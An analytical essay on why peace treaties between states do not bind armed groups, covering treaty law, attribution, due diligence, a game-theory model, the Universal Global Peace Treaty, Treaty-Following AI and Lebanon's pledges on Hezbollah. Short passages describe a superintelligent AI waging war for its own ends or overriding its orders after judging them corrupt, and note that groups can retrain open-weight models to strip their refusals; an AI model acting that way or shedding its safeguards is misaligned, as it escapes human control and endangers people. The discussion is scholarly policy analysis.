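# Why peace treaties between states do not bind armed groups, and what could constrain armed groups that have advanced AI

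## Why a treaty between states does not bind armed groups

A peace treaty is a written agreement by which states end a war between them or promise not to begin one. It creates duties for the governments that join it. But much of the world's organised violence comes from others, such as insurgents, separatists, terrorist organisations and drug cartels. International lawyers call them non-state actors, meaning people or organisations that act without a state's authority. An armed group is an organised non-state actor that uses force, whether or not a government calls it terrorist.

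Because treaties between states do not bind armed groups, governments have tried signing agreements with the groups directly, requiring one another to police their own territory, and restricting the supply of dangerous materials. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the problem more pressing, since software can now supply part of the skill that an attacker once had to learn or recruit.

Treaties between states do not bind armed groups, partly because of the law and partly because of incentives. Even if the law allowed armed groups to sign peace treaties, many would have little reason to keep them.

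### Who can make a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Every state can make treaties (Article 6), and the parties must perform them in good faith (Article 26). A state that has not joined a treaty is a "third State", and the treaty gives it neither duties nor rights unless it consents (Article 34). *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the equivalent article in a later convention, calls this principle the "consensuality and relativity of treaties". Consent to a duty must be express and in writing (Article 35), while consent to a right may be presumed (Article 36). A treaty rule can also bind third states without their consent if it becomes custom, meaning that states generally accept it as law (Article 38).

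Under this scheme, an armed group cannot become a party to a treaty. Nor can it accept a duty in writing under Article 35, because that article applies only to third states. The 1986 convention extended the law of treaties to international organisations but to no other non-state bodies.

Article 3 of the United Nations convention preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", even though these agreements are not treaties under the convention. It does not list those subjects, and whether armed groups are among them has long been disputed. Day and Katz (2020), in *Irregular Forces, Irregular Enforcement*, discuss the Stockholm Agreement of December 2018 between Yemen's recognised government and the Houthi rebels. The agreement is not a treaty, because the Houthis are not a state, and its legal status is otherwise unclear. Day and Katz, who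 have both advised non-state parties, count five courts and other judicial bodies that have considered such agreements. One refused to give the agreement international force, two left the question open, and two honoured the agreement without really examining its status.

In *Prosecutor v. Kallon* (2004), the Special Court for Sierra Leone, a tribunal for crimes committed in that country's civil war, held that an amnesty in a peace agreement with the rebel Revolutionary United Front did not bar it from trying the accused. The judges reasoned that neither Sierra Leone nor any other state had recognised the Front as an entity with legal relations of its own. They held this even though the Front was well organised and the agreement had international guarantors.

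Day and Katz see a weak trend towards recognizing agreements between governments and armed groups as binding. Governments have a motive to resist it, because a binding deal with rebels amounts to admitting that the state does not have sole authority over the use of force on its territory. Armed groups still sign documents, including special agreements on the laws of war and pledges called Deeds of Commitment. None of this binds a group to a treaty that two governments concluded without it.

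### When a group's act counts as a state's act

If the group cannot be a party to the treaty, a victim might try to hold a state responsible for what the group does. This requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and whether the law treats it as an act of a state. Private violence normally does not count as one, but the International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out the exceptions in its draft articles on state responsibility. A group's conduct counts as a state's if the group acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control, if the state later adopts the conduct as its own, or if the group is a rebel movement that becomes the government.

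Most disputes are about what "control" means, and courts have read it differently. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own support but not for the contras' killings and kidnappings, because there was no proof that it had directed or enforced those particular acts. This is the "effective control" test. In 1999 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial for war crimes. They thought "overall control" was enough for an organised armed group. A state has overall control if it not only funds and equips the group but also helps plan and supervise its military operations.

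The choice between the tests mattered when Bosnia sued Serbia over Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. The court still required proof that Serbia had effective control over each operation in which the violations took place. It found no such proof and held, by thirteen votes to two, that Serbia had not committed the genocide.

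Cassese (2007), in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, called the reasoning circular. He argued that the court announced the test in 1986 without citing any state practice, the International Law Commission adopted it because of that ruling, and the court then relied on the Commission. He also thought the test let governments escape responsibility by working through armed groups instead of their own officials. Cassese was defending the *Tadić* judgment, which he had helped to write as a judge, but his complaint about the missing evidence does not depend on that. The court held that the overall control test stretches state responsibility too far, and that a test for whether a war is international need not also determine which state is responsible for a massacre.

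Under either reading, a peace treaty leaves a wide gap in practice. A state that pays and arms a group but stays out of its planning is not responsible for the group's attacks, although it may be responsible for the support itself, as the United States was. If a group has no sponsor, there is no state behind it to sue.

### What the host state owes

A state also has a duty, called due diligence, to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory, whoever the attacker is. In the classic case, the court never learned who the attackers were. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 officers and sailors died. According to IILJ's *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), a digest from an institute at New York University, the judges gave no weight to the suggestion that Albania had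 laid the mines and found no proof of Britain's claim that Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. They still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five.

The judges held Albania responsible because they concluded that it must have known about the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the strait, and a normal lookout on the coast would have seen anyone laying mines. It gave no warning in the roughly two hours between the sighting of the British ships and the first explosion. The judges were willing to infer Albania's knowledge from circumstantial evidence because a state's exclusive control of its territory can prevent a victim from getting direct proof.

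The duty requires states to make an effort, which Denmark's position paper on international law in cyberspace describes as taking all reasonable measures to prevent, eliminate and mitigate potentially significant harm to other states. The African Union values the rule because cyberattacks are hard to attribute and often come from non-state actors, according to the statement reproduced in *Due diligence*, a work from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE in Tallinn. Whether the duty is binding online is still disputed. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 only that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory in this way.

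Even a proven breach may have few consequences for the state. The Srebrenica case also involved the duty to prevent genocide, a treaty obligation that works in much the same way. A state need not succeed, but it must use the means reasonably available to it. The ICJ found a breach because Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did and took no initiative to prevent the killings. For this breach, the court declared that Serbia had broken the convention but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that an effort by Serbia would have averted the killings.

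Due diligence therefore constrains an armed group only through a government that has the knowledge and means to act. A weak government can take every reasonable step, fail to stop the group, and still not breach its duty. Whether the victim state may then use force on that government's territory is a separate question, which has been disputed for decades in the case of Hezbollah in Lebanon.

### The exception: the law of war

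One branch of international law applies even to armed groups that have signed no treaty. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, share an identical Article 3, known as Common Article 3. It covers armed conflicts that are not between states and binds "each Party to the conflict", including rebels. All parties must treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting and must care for the wounded and sick. The article bans murder, torture, hostage-taking, humiliating treatment and sentencing people without a proper court. Under its last sentence, applying these rules does not change the parties' legal status, so governments could accept them without recognising the rebels.

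Lawyers broadly agree that armed groups have these duties but disagree about why. One long-standing explanation is that a state makes law for everyone under its authority, so when it ratifies the conventions it binds its nationals, including those who later take up arms against it. This covers many groups, but it derives the rebels' duties from a government they reject. Another explanation is that the rules of Common Article 3 have become general law through custom, and general law applies to any organisation capable of holding international duties. This avoids the problem of consent but brings back the dispute in *Kallon* over whether an armed group has legal personality.

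Some lawyers instead base a group's obligations on what it does. If it governs territory and claims to act for the people there, it takes on the duties that come with that role. This theory fits the Houthis far better than a cell of ten people. Others start from the individual fighter, whom an international court can convict of murdering prisoners even if his organisation has signed nothing. If a group has publicly committed to the rules, its consent is another basis for holding it to them. The International Law Commission did not choose among these theories, but it accepted that an insurrectional movement may itself be responsible when its forces breach humanitarian law.

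This exception is narrow. Common Article 3 regulates how a group fights, but it does not make fighting itself illegal under international law, whereas a peace treaty is meant to stop the fighting. It also applies only once violence amounts to an armed conflict between organised parties. Additional Protocol II, the 1977 treaty on civil wars, has a higher threshold. A group must have a responsible command and control enough territory to sustain military operations, and riots and isolated acts of violence do not count. Many terrorist cells and most criminal gangs never reach either threshold.

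### Four conditions, and the one that is hardest to repair

When a treaty between states holds, it is because the states have consented to it, others can trace breaches to them and check their conduct through inspectors, satellites or accounts, and they lose something by breaking it. States usually meet these four conditions, if imperfectly. They have capitals, declared armies, fixed installations and foreign trade, and under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach entitles the other side to suspend or end the treaty.

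An armed group usually has not consented to a treaty between states, because nobody asked it to. Compliance is also hard to verify, because the group can deny an attack or claim one it did not carry out, its members live among civilians, and inspectors have no right of entry. Separate agreements, forensic work or access to the group's territory can partly remedy these problems. It is harder to create effective penalties for breaking a deal, because they depend on what the group wants and owns.

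Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two sides repeatedly choose whether to keep the peace or cheat. A side receives R in every round of peace. If it cheats while the other side keeps the peace, it receives T, the gain from a surprise attack. The other side then retaliates permanently, so every later round brings only P, the value of the resulting conflict. A weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one.

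Lasting peace is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Cheating is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Peace is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and rearranging gives the threshold:

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so a government that values next year at 60 per cent of this year will keep the treaty. An armed group may lose little from retaliation because it has no cities or trade and its fighters already live in hiding. If its P is 2.8, the threshold rises to 2/2.2, about 0.91. A commander who sees a one-in-five chance each year of being dead or deposed, and who cares only about the years he is in charge, cannot have a weight above 0.8, so he cheats. A group may even prefer conflict to peace, because war can bring it recruits, ransom money and smuggling routes that peace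 would take away. If its P is 3.5, the threshold is 1.33, which no weight can reach. Some spoilers, the leaders or factions who use violence to undermine a peace agreement, are probably in this position.

So far the model assumes that everyone learns at once who cheated. Suppose instead that others trace a breach only with probability q in each round, and that the group goes on cheating until they do. The condition becomes w/(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(q(R − P)), and poor attribution raises the bar for everyone:

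| Actor (T = 5, R = 3) | P | Chance of tracing a breach | Weight on the future that peace needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with much to lose | 1 | certain | 0.50 |
| The same state | 1 | one in four | 0.80 |
| Group that loses little | 2.8 | certain | 0.91 |
| The same group | 2.8 | one in four | 0.98 |
| Group that prefers conflict | 3.5 | certain | none suffices |

The payoffs are invented, and nobody can measure them for a real group, but they show that the counter-argument has to be about P.

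The counter-argument is that states can deter many armed groups. A group that holds towns, collects taxes and depends on supporters has a lot to lose, and its P may be close to a state's. It may also have a patron whose help it could lose. The ICJ found that the Bosnian Serb authorities would have had far fewer options if Belgrade had withdrawn its support. The group may also want recognition. Day and Katz suggest that concern for reputation, which gives states a reason to comply, might also influence groups that deal repeatedly with other governments and hope to become something like a state.

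Governments can also change R and T. An amnesty or seats in parliament raise R, and at R = 4 even the group with P = 2.8 needs a weight of only 0.45. Better defences lower T, and at T = 3.5, with R back at 3, the same group needs a weight of 0.71.

The argument seems right for groups of this kind, and it helps explain why some ceasefires with rebels last. It weakens as the group becomes less like a state. Retaliation against a town also kills civilians, and anger at their deaths can bring in recruits, which raises P. A leader who wants peace may not control every faction. A cell of a few people with no territory, no constituency and no plan to survive the attack has almost nothing that a government could threaten. The remaining option is to lower T by keeping the cell from getting the means of attack, through defences or supply control. Supply control regulates those who provide an input,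 such as chemicals, chips or access to an AI model. It does not need the attacker's consent, but it does need the cooperation of the suppliers or of the states that govern them.

### What AI changes

Arms control has mostly dealt with physical objects. Al Majalla's magazine article *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* contrasts tanks, missiles and chemical stocks, which inspectors can count, with AI software, which people can copy, modify and pass on quickly. An owner whose AI model is copied still has the model but loses control over who else uses it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model, so a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it. Inspection is also harder because a computer running a model for an attack looks much like one running it for a business. Training the most capable models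 still takes large quantities of specialised chips, so inspectors could count chips at the suppliers, but they would find very little to count among attackers.

AI may also reduce the number of people an attack requires. Tran, in *Leveling the Battlefield*, a graduate student's commentary for the research institute Pacific Forum, points out that fighter aircraft and nuclear weapons required money and scientists that only wealthy governments had, whereas many AI tools are cheap, commercially available or open-source. In the model, T rises for a small group while what it stands to lose stays the same. Fewer accomplices also mean fewer informers and fewer messages to intercept, so q falls. The size of the effect depends on the uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person over what they could do without it, for example with a web search, and uplift varies greatly by task. A cell that wants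 a nerve agent still has to obtain the chemicals and make the agent, while one that wants to break into a computer network may need little more than a capable model and an internet connection.

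## The Universal Global Peace Treaty: a proposal that leaves armed groups out

The proposed Universal Global Peace Treaty would cover every state and every kind of war, but neither the 2020 draft nor the 2022 revision would bind armed groups. Draper (2020) proposed it in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* to reduce the risk of a war fought with, or by, an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system more intelligent than humans. Carayannis and Draper (2022) revised the proposal under the same title in the journal *AI & Society*, and they expect states to promise more than the 2020 draft did.

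### Why a peace treaty

Carayannis and Draper worry that a government might use an ASI to conquer the others, which they call ASI-enabled war, or that an ASI might start a war for its own ends, which they call ASI-directed war. On ASI-directed war, they rely on Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who argue that any AI system with goals spanning the whole Earth will develop the goal of defeating its rivals, and will need weapons to do it. War could also come before anyone has built an ASI, if a nuclear power attacks a rival that seems close to having one.

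Most researchers try to build safeguards into the AI itself, such as goals that reflect human values. Carayannis and Draper expect that a government controlling an ASI would undo these safeguards by ordering programmers to adjust its goals to the national interest. A hasty change could leave the system with contradictory goals and make it more likely to use force. Carayannis and Draper therefore want a constraint that does not depend on the programmers. They hope a peace treaty would reduce the hostility that drives governments to race to build ASI, and would show a future ASI that people value peace.

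### From five protocols to one

The main body of Draper's 2020 treaty commits a state to universal peace, which he measures by falling war deaths. He describes this part as largely symbolic and unenforceable. The firmer promises are in five optional protocols, and a state must accept at least one to join. The 2022 article moves the ban on war between states into the main body.

| | 2020 draft | 2022 article |
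|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | A general commitment to peace | The same, plus a promise not to declare or wage war on other states |
| Optional protocols | Five: on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war; on conventional war between states; on declaring a state of war; on ending existing international conflicts; on ending internal conflicts | One, on ending internal conflicts |
| How internal conflicts end | A negotiated peace treaty | Arbitration by a peace commission, such as the UN Peacebuilding Commission |
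| AI weapons | Covered by the protocol on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war | Covered by the main treaty and by a separate Cyberweapons and AI Convention |
| Enforcement | Sanctions and, for the two protocols against waging war, armed action through the UN | Complaints to the UN |
| Entry into force | 40 ratifications | 40 ratifications |

The draft let a state join by accepting only the protocol against declaring that a state of war exists. Draper finds that the last two such declarations came in 2008, over Georgia, and in 2012, between Sudan and South Sudan. A government could have signed that protocol and kept fighting undeclared wars, which are the kind governments mostly fight. The 2022 version closes this loophole.

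Enforcement is still weak. Carayannis and Draper say the UN could enforce the treaty under Article 2 of its Charter. That article bans force between states, but the power to order sanctions or military action belongs to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Two of them, the United States and China, are also the most likely to build an ASI. The treaty could enter into force without either country, because forty ratifications are only about a fifth of the UN's members.

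Draper wrote in 2020 that because only states can join, the treaty "avoids the thorny problem of non-state actors", and he conceded in the abstract that the strategy "cannot cope" with them. The abstract of the 2022 article drops this concession, although nothing in the new design justifies dropping it. The protocol on internal conflicts is still a promise by governments. Arbitration normally requires both sides to accept the arbitrator, and the article leaves open how a rebel group would do that, or what would happen if it rejected the ruling. The protocol also covers only internal armed conflicts, so a peace commission would have nothing to arbitrate if a criminal network attacked foreign hospitals over the internet.

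Draper defends the proposal by arguing that only a minority of states are at war at any time, so a treaty that brings gradual improvement is worth having. That argument is reasonable for a treaty about war between states, but it does little to address armed groups. A more recent draft shows how much further a treaty on internal wars could go.

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a peacebuilding organisation, has been working on such a treaty since its founder, Mark Freeman, began the template in 2015, according to IFIT's *Welcome to the Peace Treaty Initiative*. Under IFIT's *Draft Articles of The Convention for the Support, Protection and Acceleration* (2026), a government with an actual or potential civil war on its territory can ask the other member states to admit the conflict to a support scheme. The request goes through unless they reject it within 60 days. The negotiating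 parties can then get expert advice, money and diplomatic immunity for their mediators, and any final accord they sign is presumed lawful. Article 19 also allows an armed group to deposit a written pledge to negotiate and to follow the relevant parts of the convention. As with Common Article 3, this does not change the group's legal status.

IFIT's draft convention lets an armed group consent to something, which the Universal Global Peace Treaty does not. But only the government can ask for a conflict to be admitted or withdrawn. The members can end their support if the government manifestly abuses the terms, but the draft sets no penalty for a group that breaks its pledge. The convention needs 20 ratifications, and IFIT has only just opened the diplomatic phase. Even in force, it would help only with groups that want a settlement, because a group that wants to keep fighting would not write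 the letter.

### The Cyberweapons and AI Convention

The separate convention is the part of the 2022 proposal that deals most directly with AI. It has 15 articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and its central promise closely follows that treaty's wording. Each member state would agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain cyberweapons, including AI cyberweapons, or weapons based on artificial general intelligence (AI at or above the human level) or on ASI.

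The promise again comes from states. Weapons bans usually reach private people through the criminal laws that member states pass, and those laws work only as well as the police who enforce them. Cyber weapons are also harder to ban than anthrax warheads, which have no peaceful use. A company can use a program that finds software flaws to repair them, and a gang can use the same program to exploit them. A general-purpose AI model might do both, along with many harmless tasks. A government could therefore sign the convention, dismantle its own cyber arsenal, and still have on its territory many privately owned models that an armed group could use for attacks.

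The convention could still reduce one danger from armed groups. Carayannis and Draper note that someone could steal or confiscate an ASI after its deployment and repurpose it for war. Less capable systems could be stolen too, and armed groups would have fewer to steal if governments built fewer AI weapons.

### Standing among states, and standing among followers

Carayannis and Draper use "conforming instrumentalism" to explain why states would join the treaty. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla developed this theory in 2017 from British and American archives on the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Sceptics think governments sign such treaties to win approval and ignore them when complying becomes too burdensome. Others think governments expect to gain from mutual restraint, believe in the rules, or want to belong to a respected group of states. Mantilla found a mixture of these motives.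 Officials calculated national advantage, especially over the most demanding provisions, but they referred to social pressure throughout. British officials thought that Britain, as a civilised state, ought to lead. American officials cared enough about world opinion that a breach by another country would not automatically release the United States from its obligations. They also wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union but did not manage to.

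Carayannis and Draper infer that a global peace treaty could attract states in the same way, as long as its terms are not too onerous. Governments would gain prestige by sponsoring it and lose prestige by opposing it. This is plausible for signing but weaker evidence about compliance, because the archives mostly explain why two governments joined. Carayannis and Draper point out that joining and complying are separate decisions. The Geneva Conventions also left governments free to go to war, so accepting them was a much smaller concession than giving up war would be.

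With armed groups, the theory may work in reverse. It assumes that an actor wants the approval of other states, but a militant leader depends on fighters, donors and possible recruits, some of whom admire him because governments condemn him. Mantilla describes states that conform to keep their rank among similar states. Militant groups have their own community, in which a spectacular attack can raise a group's rank. In February 2014 al-Qaeda disowned the Islamic State, partly for refusing its orders. By the end of June the Islamic State had captured Mosul and declared a caliphate, and foreign recruits were travelling to join it. If being disowned by al-Qaeda did the group so little harm, a resolution from a conference of governments would probably have done less.

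The repeated game from the previous section shows how social pressure can make peace easier to keep. A state with T = 5 (surprise attack), R = 3 (peace) and P = 1 (conflict) needed to put a weight of at least 0.5 on the future to keep the peace. If breaking the peace also makes the state lose one unit of standing in the round of the attack and in every later round, T drops to 4 and P to 0, and the threshold falls to 0.25.

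The group that loses little from retaliation, with T = 5 and P = 2.8, needed a weight of 0.91 on the future, which a patient leadership might just reach. If defiance earns it one unit of standing per round among its followers, T becomes 6 and P becomes 3.8. Conflict is now worth more to the group than peace, and no weight on the future is enough. The one-unit figure is invented, but a gain of any size would raise the weight needed.

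The theory could still work for the rebel movements Day and Katz have in mind, which hope to govern and care about their reputation abroad. But such movements would need a way to take part and earn credit for it, and the Universal Global Peace Treaty has no provision for them to sign.

### One defector among many

Carayannis and Draper raise another objection to their own proposal, the "unilateralist's curse". The term comes from a 2016 paper by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, who imagined a group of well-meaning people, any of whom could take a risky step alone, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each judges independently whether the step would do more good than harm. Whoever most overestimates its benefits goes ahead, so the larger the group, the likelier it is that someone acts when nobody should. Carayannis and Draper use the term more loosely, for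 a single rogue actor who wrecks an arrangement that everyone else respects.

The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If each of n actors has a probability p of acting in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten governments each have a 1 per cent chance of launching a catastrophic AI attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is 9.6 per cent. A treaty that halved each government's probability would reduce this to 4.9 per cent, which would be an excellent result. But if a hundred armed groups also have the same capability and the same 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one attack is 66.9 per cent without the treaty and 65.2 per cent with it, because the treaty changes the behaviour of only ten of the 110 actors.

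These figures are only an illustration, and today no armed group has a capability like that of a major government. But they show why the value of a treaty between states depends on how far the technology has spread. Restraining governments is most of the task while only a few governments have the dangerous systems, but a small part of it once a hundred groups have them.

In reply, Carayannis and Draper cite three remedies from Bostrom and his co-authors. The actors can deliberate together before anyone acts, defer to the group's judgement of the facts, or defer to its judgement of what is right. Drafting and ratifying a treaty could involve all three. These remedies suit the problem Bostrom and his co-authors described, because a well-meaning scientist has reason to reconsider if forty colleagues disagree. A terrorist who wants a massacre is not mistaken about whether it would benefit humanity,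 so forty objections would give him no reason to stop.

Their other reply is that a treaty helps the world unite against a violator. Once others detected an ASI-enabled war, the breach would bring universal condemnation and therefore the strongest resistance. They admit that this may not prevent a state from starting such a war. The argument has some force against states, because a clear legal breach makes it easier to assemble sanctions and allies, but it adds little against armed groups. Almost every government already treats terrorist attacks as crimes, and the usual obstacle to a response is finding and reaching the people responsible.

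### What the treaty could do indirectly

A treaty that does not bind armed groups might still deprive them of things they need, most obviously a sponsor. Some of the most dangerous groups receive money, weapons and training from governments that want to hurt a rival without fighting it openly. If those governments sincerely made peace, they would have less use for proxies. Carayannis and Draper give the example of the Syrian civil war, which drew in Iran, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They say the treaty could make that conflict less severe if enough of the outside powers signed.

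But a ban on interstate war could also encourage proxy war. If open war becomes less attractive, a hostile government may prefer to work through an armed group, as long as it can deny its role. The "effective control" test already makes denial easier for a sponsor that does not direct the attacks. To close this route, the treaty would have to make arming or financing a group against another state a breach in its own right, and specify what evidence would prove it. As the 2022 article describes it, the main commitment is not to declare or engage in interstate war, so a sponsor could argue that it has done neither.

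Ending civil wars would help more. These wars give armed groups territory, recruits and a supply of weapons, and some of the groups outlast the cause that produced them. But the protocol on internal conflicts is optional, and governments fighting rebels have the most reason to refuse it, because arbitration would treat the rebels as an equal party. Governments without a civil war could join easily, though they would have no internal conflict to arbitrate.

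Peace might also save governments money. Draper adopts the political scientist Glenn Paige's idea that governments could use the savings from weapons to build a wealthier and fairer society, and Carayannis and Draper expect military spending to fall as a share of national income while health spending rises. Governments could spend part of the savings on policing and computer security, but the proposal doesn't reserve money for them, and a finance ministry in peacetime might cut spending on intelligence services as well as weapons.

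These effects would be slow. They would be strongest against groups that have a sponsor, a territory or a war to fight, and would barely affect a few people with a laptop and some savings.

### Could the AI itself respect the treaty?

Carayannis and Draper suggest that an ASI might read the treaty and refrain from war. They borrow the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. They argue that a widely ratified peace treaty would be evidence that humanity would want peace under those conditions. An ASI under orders to conquer the world would then have to account for the conflict between its orders and the treaty, and might conclude that politicians had corrupted its goals. If it saw itself as part of the community of treaty members, it might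 also want to avoid their condemnation. Carayannis and Draper suggest that researchers study whether to invite a young ASI to sign.

Most of this depends on an assumption about the ASI's values. Carayannis and Draper accept Bostrom's view that a superintelligence need not share any human values. A system with no concern for those values could understand the treaty and still disregard it. Fear of retaliation might restrain it, but only while humans could hurt it, and a treaty does not make humans stronger. Carayannis and Draper concede that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if the ASI sees international politics purely as a contest for power. Their abstract acknowledges that the strategy depends on the ASI's values, saying it could influence an ASI "particularly if it values conforming instrumentalism and peace". Giving an ASI those values is the hard part, and the treaty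 would not do it.

A later legal article, *Treaty-Following AI*, proposes relying on engineering instead of this hope. It describes AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, which would obey their users except where an instruction would breach a designated "AI-guiding treaty". Suppose two governments agree that their AI agents will never attack each other's power grids, and each configures its agents to treat the text as a limit on what they may do. If an officer of any rank then orders an attack on the other side's grid, the agent refuses. The technique would resemble AI companies' existing use of written principles to shape their models' behaviour. Where the text is unclear, the agent could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or the parties could set up a special body to decide.

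This has advantages for states. A government could show its rival that its agents have this limit, which might need less intrusive inspection than watching everything they do. Developers would only have to train a superintelligence to refuse certain things reliably, not give it a sense of international community, though the article acknowledges that technical obstacles remain. The article also argues that the law should treat the agents' actions as those of the state that deploys them, which would avoid repeating the disputes over control.

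The scheme works because each government accepts limits on its own agents in exchange for the same limits on the other side's. An armed group has made no such bargain. It picks its own model, and nobody checks how the group configures it. If the group downloads an open-weight model trained to refuse illegal attacks, it can train the model further until the refusals weaken or disappear, or look for another model without them. *Treaty-Following AI* explicitly covers only agents that states deploy, and leaves those of private actors as a critical question for later work.

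The hope that an AI would weigh the treaty for itself fails for similar reasons. A group needs only a model good enough to find a software flaw or write a convincing message, not a superintelligence that reflects on the will of humanity, and the simpler model will usually do what its operator has trained it to do. If the group did obtain a system that refused to carry out an attack because of a treaty, its members would see the refusal as a fault and try to fix it.

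Armed groups would find it much harder to train away a model's refusals if they did not hold a copy of the model. When a company runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, customers cannot retrain it at will, and the company can build the same refusals into the service for every customer, including members of armed groups. Governments could require this in a treaty among themselves. The requirement would be a form of supply control, and it would work only as long as attackers had no comparable model to download.

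## Lebanon and Hezbollah: a state that promises to restrain an armed group

An armed group that has signed no treaty still operates from some state's territory, and its enemies can ask that state to promise to restrain it. Lebanon has made such promises about Hezbollah since 2006. Hezbollah, a Shiite movement that Iran supports, has seats in Lebanon's cabinet and parliament, but it also has its own army, which the government does not command.

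### What Lebanon promised and what Hezbollah accepted

In July 2006 Hezbollah attacked Israel and set off a month of war. To end it, the UN Security Council passed *Resolution 1701 (2006)*, which called on Hezbollah to stop all attacks and on Israel to stop all offensive operations. The Lebanese army would move into the south with UNIFIL, a UN peacekeeping force, while Israeli troops left. The resolution also called for an area without Hezbollah fighters or weapons between the Litani river and the Blue Line, which serves as the border with Israel, and for every armed group in Lebanon to disarm eventually.

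The resolution mostly made requests. The Council "called for" a ceasefire and called on Israel and Lebanon to support a long-term solution that included disarmament. It used the language of a binding decision for an arms embargo, under which all states must stop their nationals from supplying weapons or military training to anyone in Lebanon without the government's permission. The firmest duty in the resolution was therefore to control supply, and it fell on states. UNIFIL could have up to 15,000 troops, but the Council told it to monitor the truce and help the Lebanese army, not to disarm Hezbollah itself.

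Hezbollah's leader at the time, Hassan Nasrallah, confirmed the resolution, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1701 (2006)*, a summary by the Israeli policy institute ECF. He was accepting a ceasefire, and Hezbollah kept its weapons and later acquired many more. In October 2023 it began firing at Israel again, in support of Hamas. By the next truce, Israel's campaign had killed more than 3,700 people in Lebanon in a year, The National reported in *Full text of the Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire agreement* (2024).

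The truce began on 27 November 2024. The French and American ambassadors to the UN sent its terms to the Security Council in *Letter dated 29 November 2024* (de Rivière and Thomas-Greenfield, 2024). The terms are written as an announcement of what France and the United States understood Israel and Lebanon to have promised. Lebanon "will prevent" Hezbollah and all other armed groups on its territory from carrying out any operations against Israel. It would also control all arms imports and production, and dismantle unauthorised military sites, starting south of the Litani. Israel would carry out no offensive operations against Lebanese targets and would withdraw within 60 days.

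Lebanon promised more than due diligence. It promised to prevent any attack, so a single rocket attack breaks the promise, however hard Lebanon tried to stop it. Lebanon made this promise about Hezbollah, whose forces were arguably stronger than the Lebanese army.

The terms preserve each state's right of self-defence, and the two governments have since disagreed about what that allows. The United States reportedly also gave Israel security assurances in an unpublished side letter, according to *The United States and France Facilitate Cessation of Hostilities*, a note in a law journal. Hezbollah was not a party, though its new leader, Naim Qassem, said that week that the group had approved the truce. Hezbollah has since maintained that the duty to disarm applies only south of the Litani.

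### Fourteen months of partial success

In August 2025 Lebanon's cabinet decided that only the state could hold weapons, and it told the army to start enforcing this in the south. According to the UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 1701 (2006)* (2026), the army had over 9,000 soldiers south of the Litani by 20 February 2026. The army said that since December 2024 it had closed 235 underground facilities, sealed 11 irregular river crossings, and seized 579 rocket launchers and more than 3.8 million weapons or related items, presumably mostly ammunition. On 8 January 2026 it announced that its plan had reached an advanced stage in the south, except in areas Israel still occupied. The next phases would cover the land up to the Awali river, then Beirut and Mount Lebanon, and then the Bekaa valley in the east.

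These are the army's own figures, but UNIFIL's observations partly support them. Peacekeepers found 73 unguarded arms caches in the four months, and the army reported removing 98 per cent of those the peacekeepers referred to it. The finds also show that many weapons remained in the area more than a year after the truce.

In the same period, UNIFIL's radars tracked 242 trajectories of rockets, mortar shells and artillery shells crossing the Blue Line from south to north, and none from north to south. Israel kept five positions inside Lebanon and continued bombing. The UN human rights office counted at least 134 civilians killed by Israeli operations in Lebanon since the truce began, while the Secretary-General noted no reported casualties in Israel.

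Lebanon counted 4,229 Israeli violations of the ceasefire by mid-November 2025, and Israel counted more than 1,900 by Hezbollah by mid-December. Because so little fire was coming into Israel from Lebanon, Israel's complaints were presumably mostly about weapons and rebuilding. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Hezbollah was trying to rearm and that Israel would use its right to self-defence "as stipulated in the ceasefire conditions".

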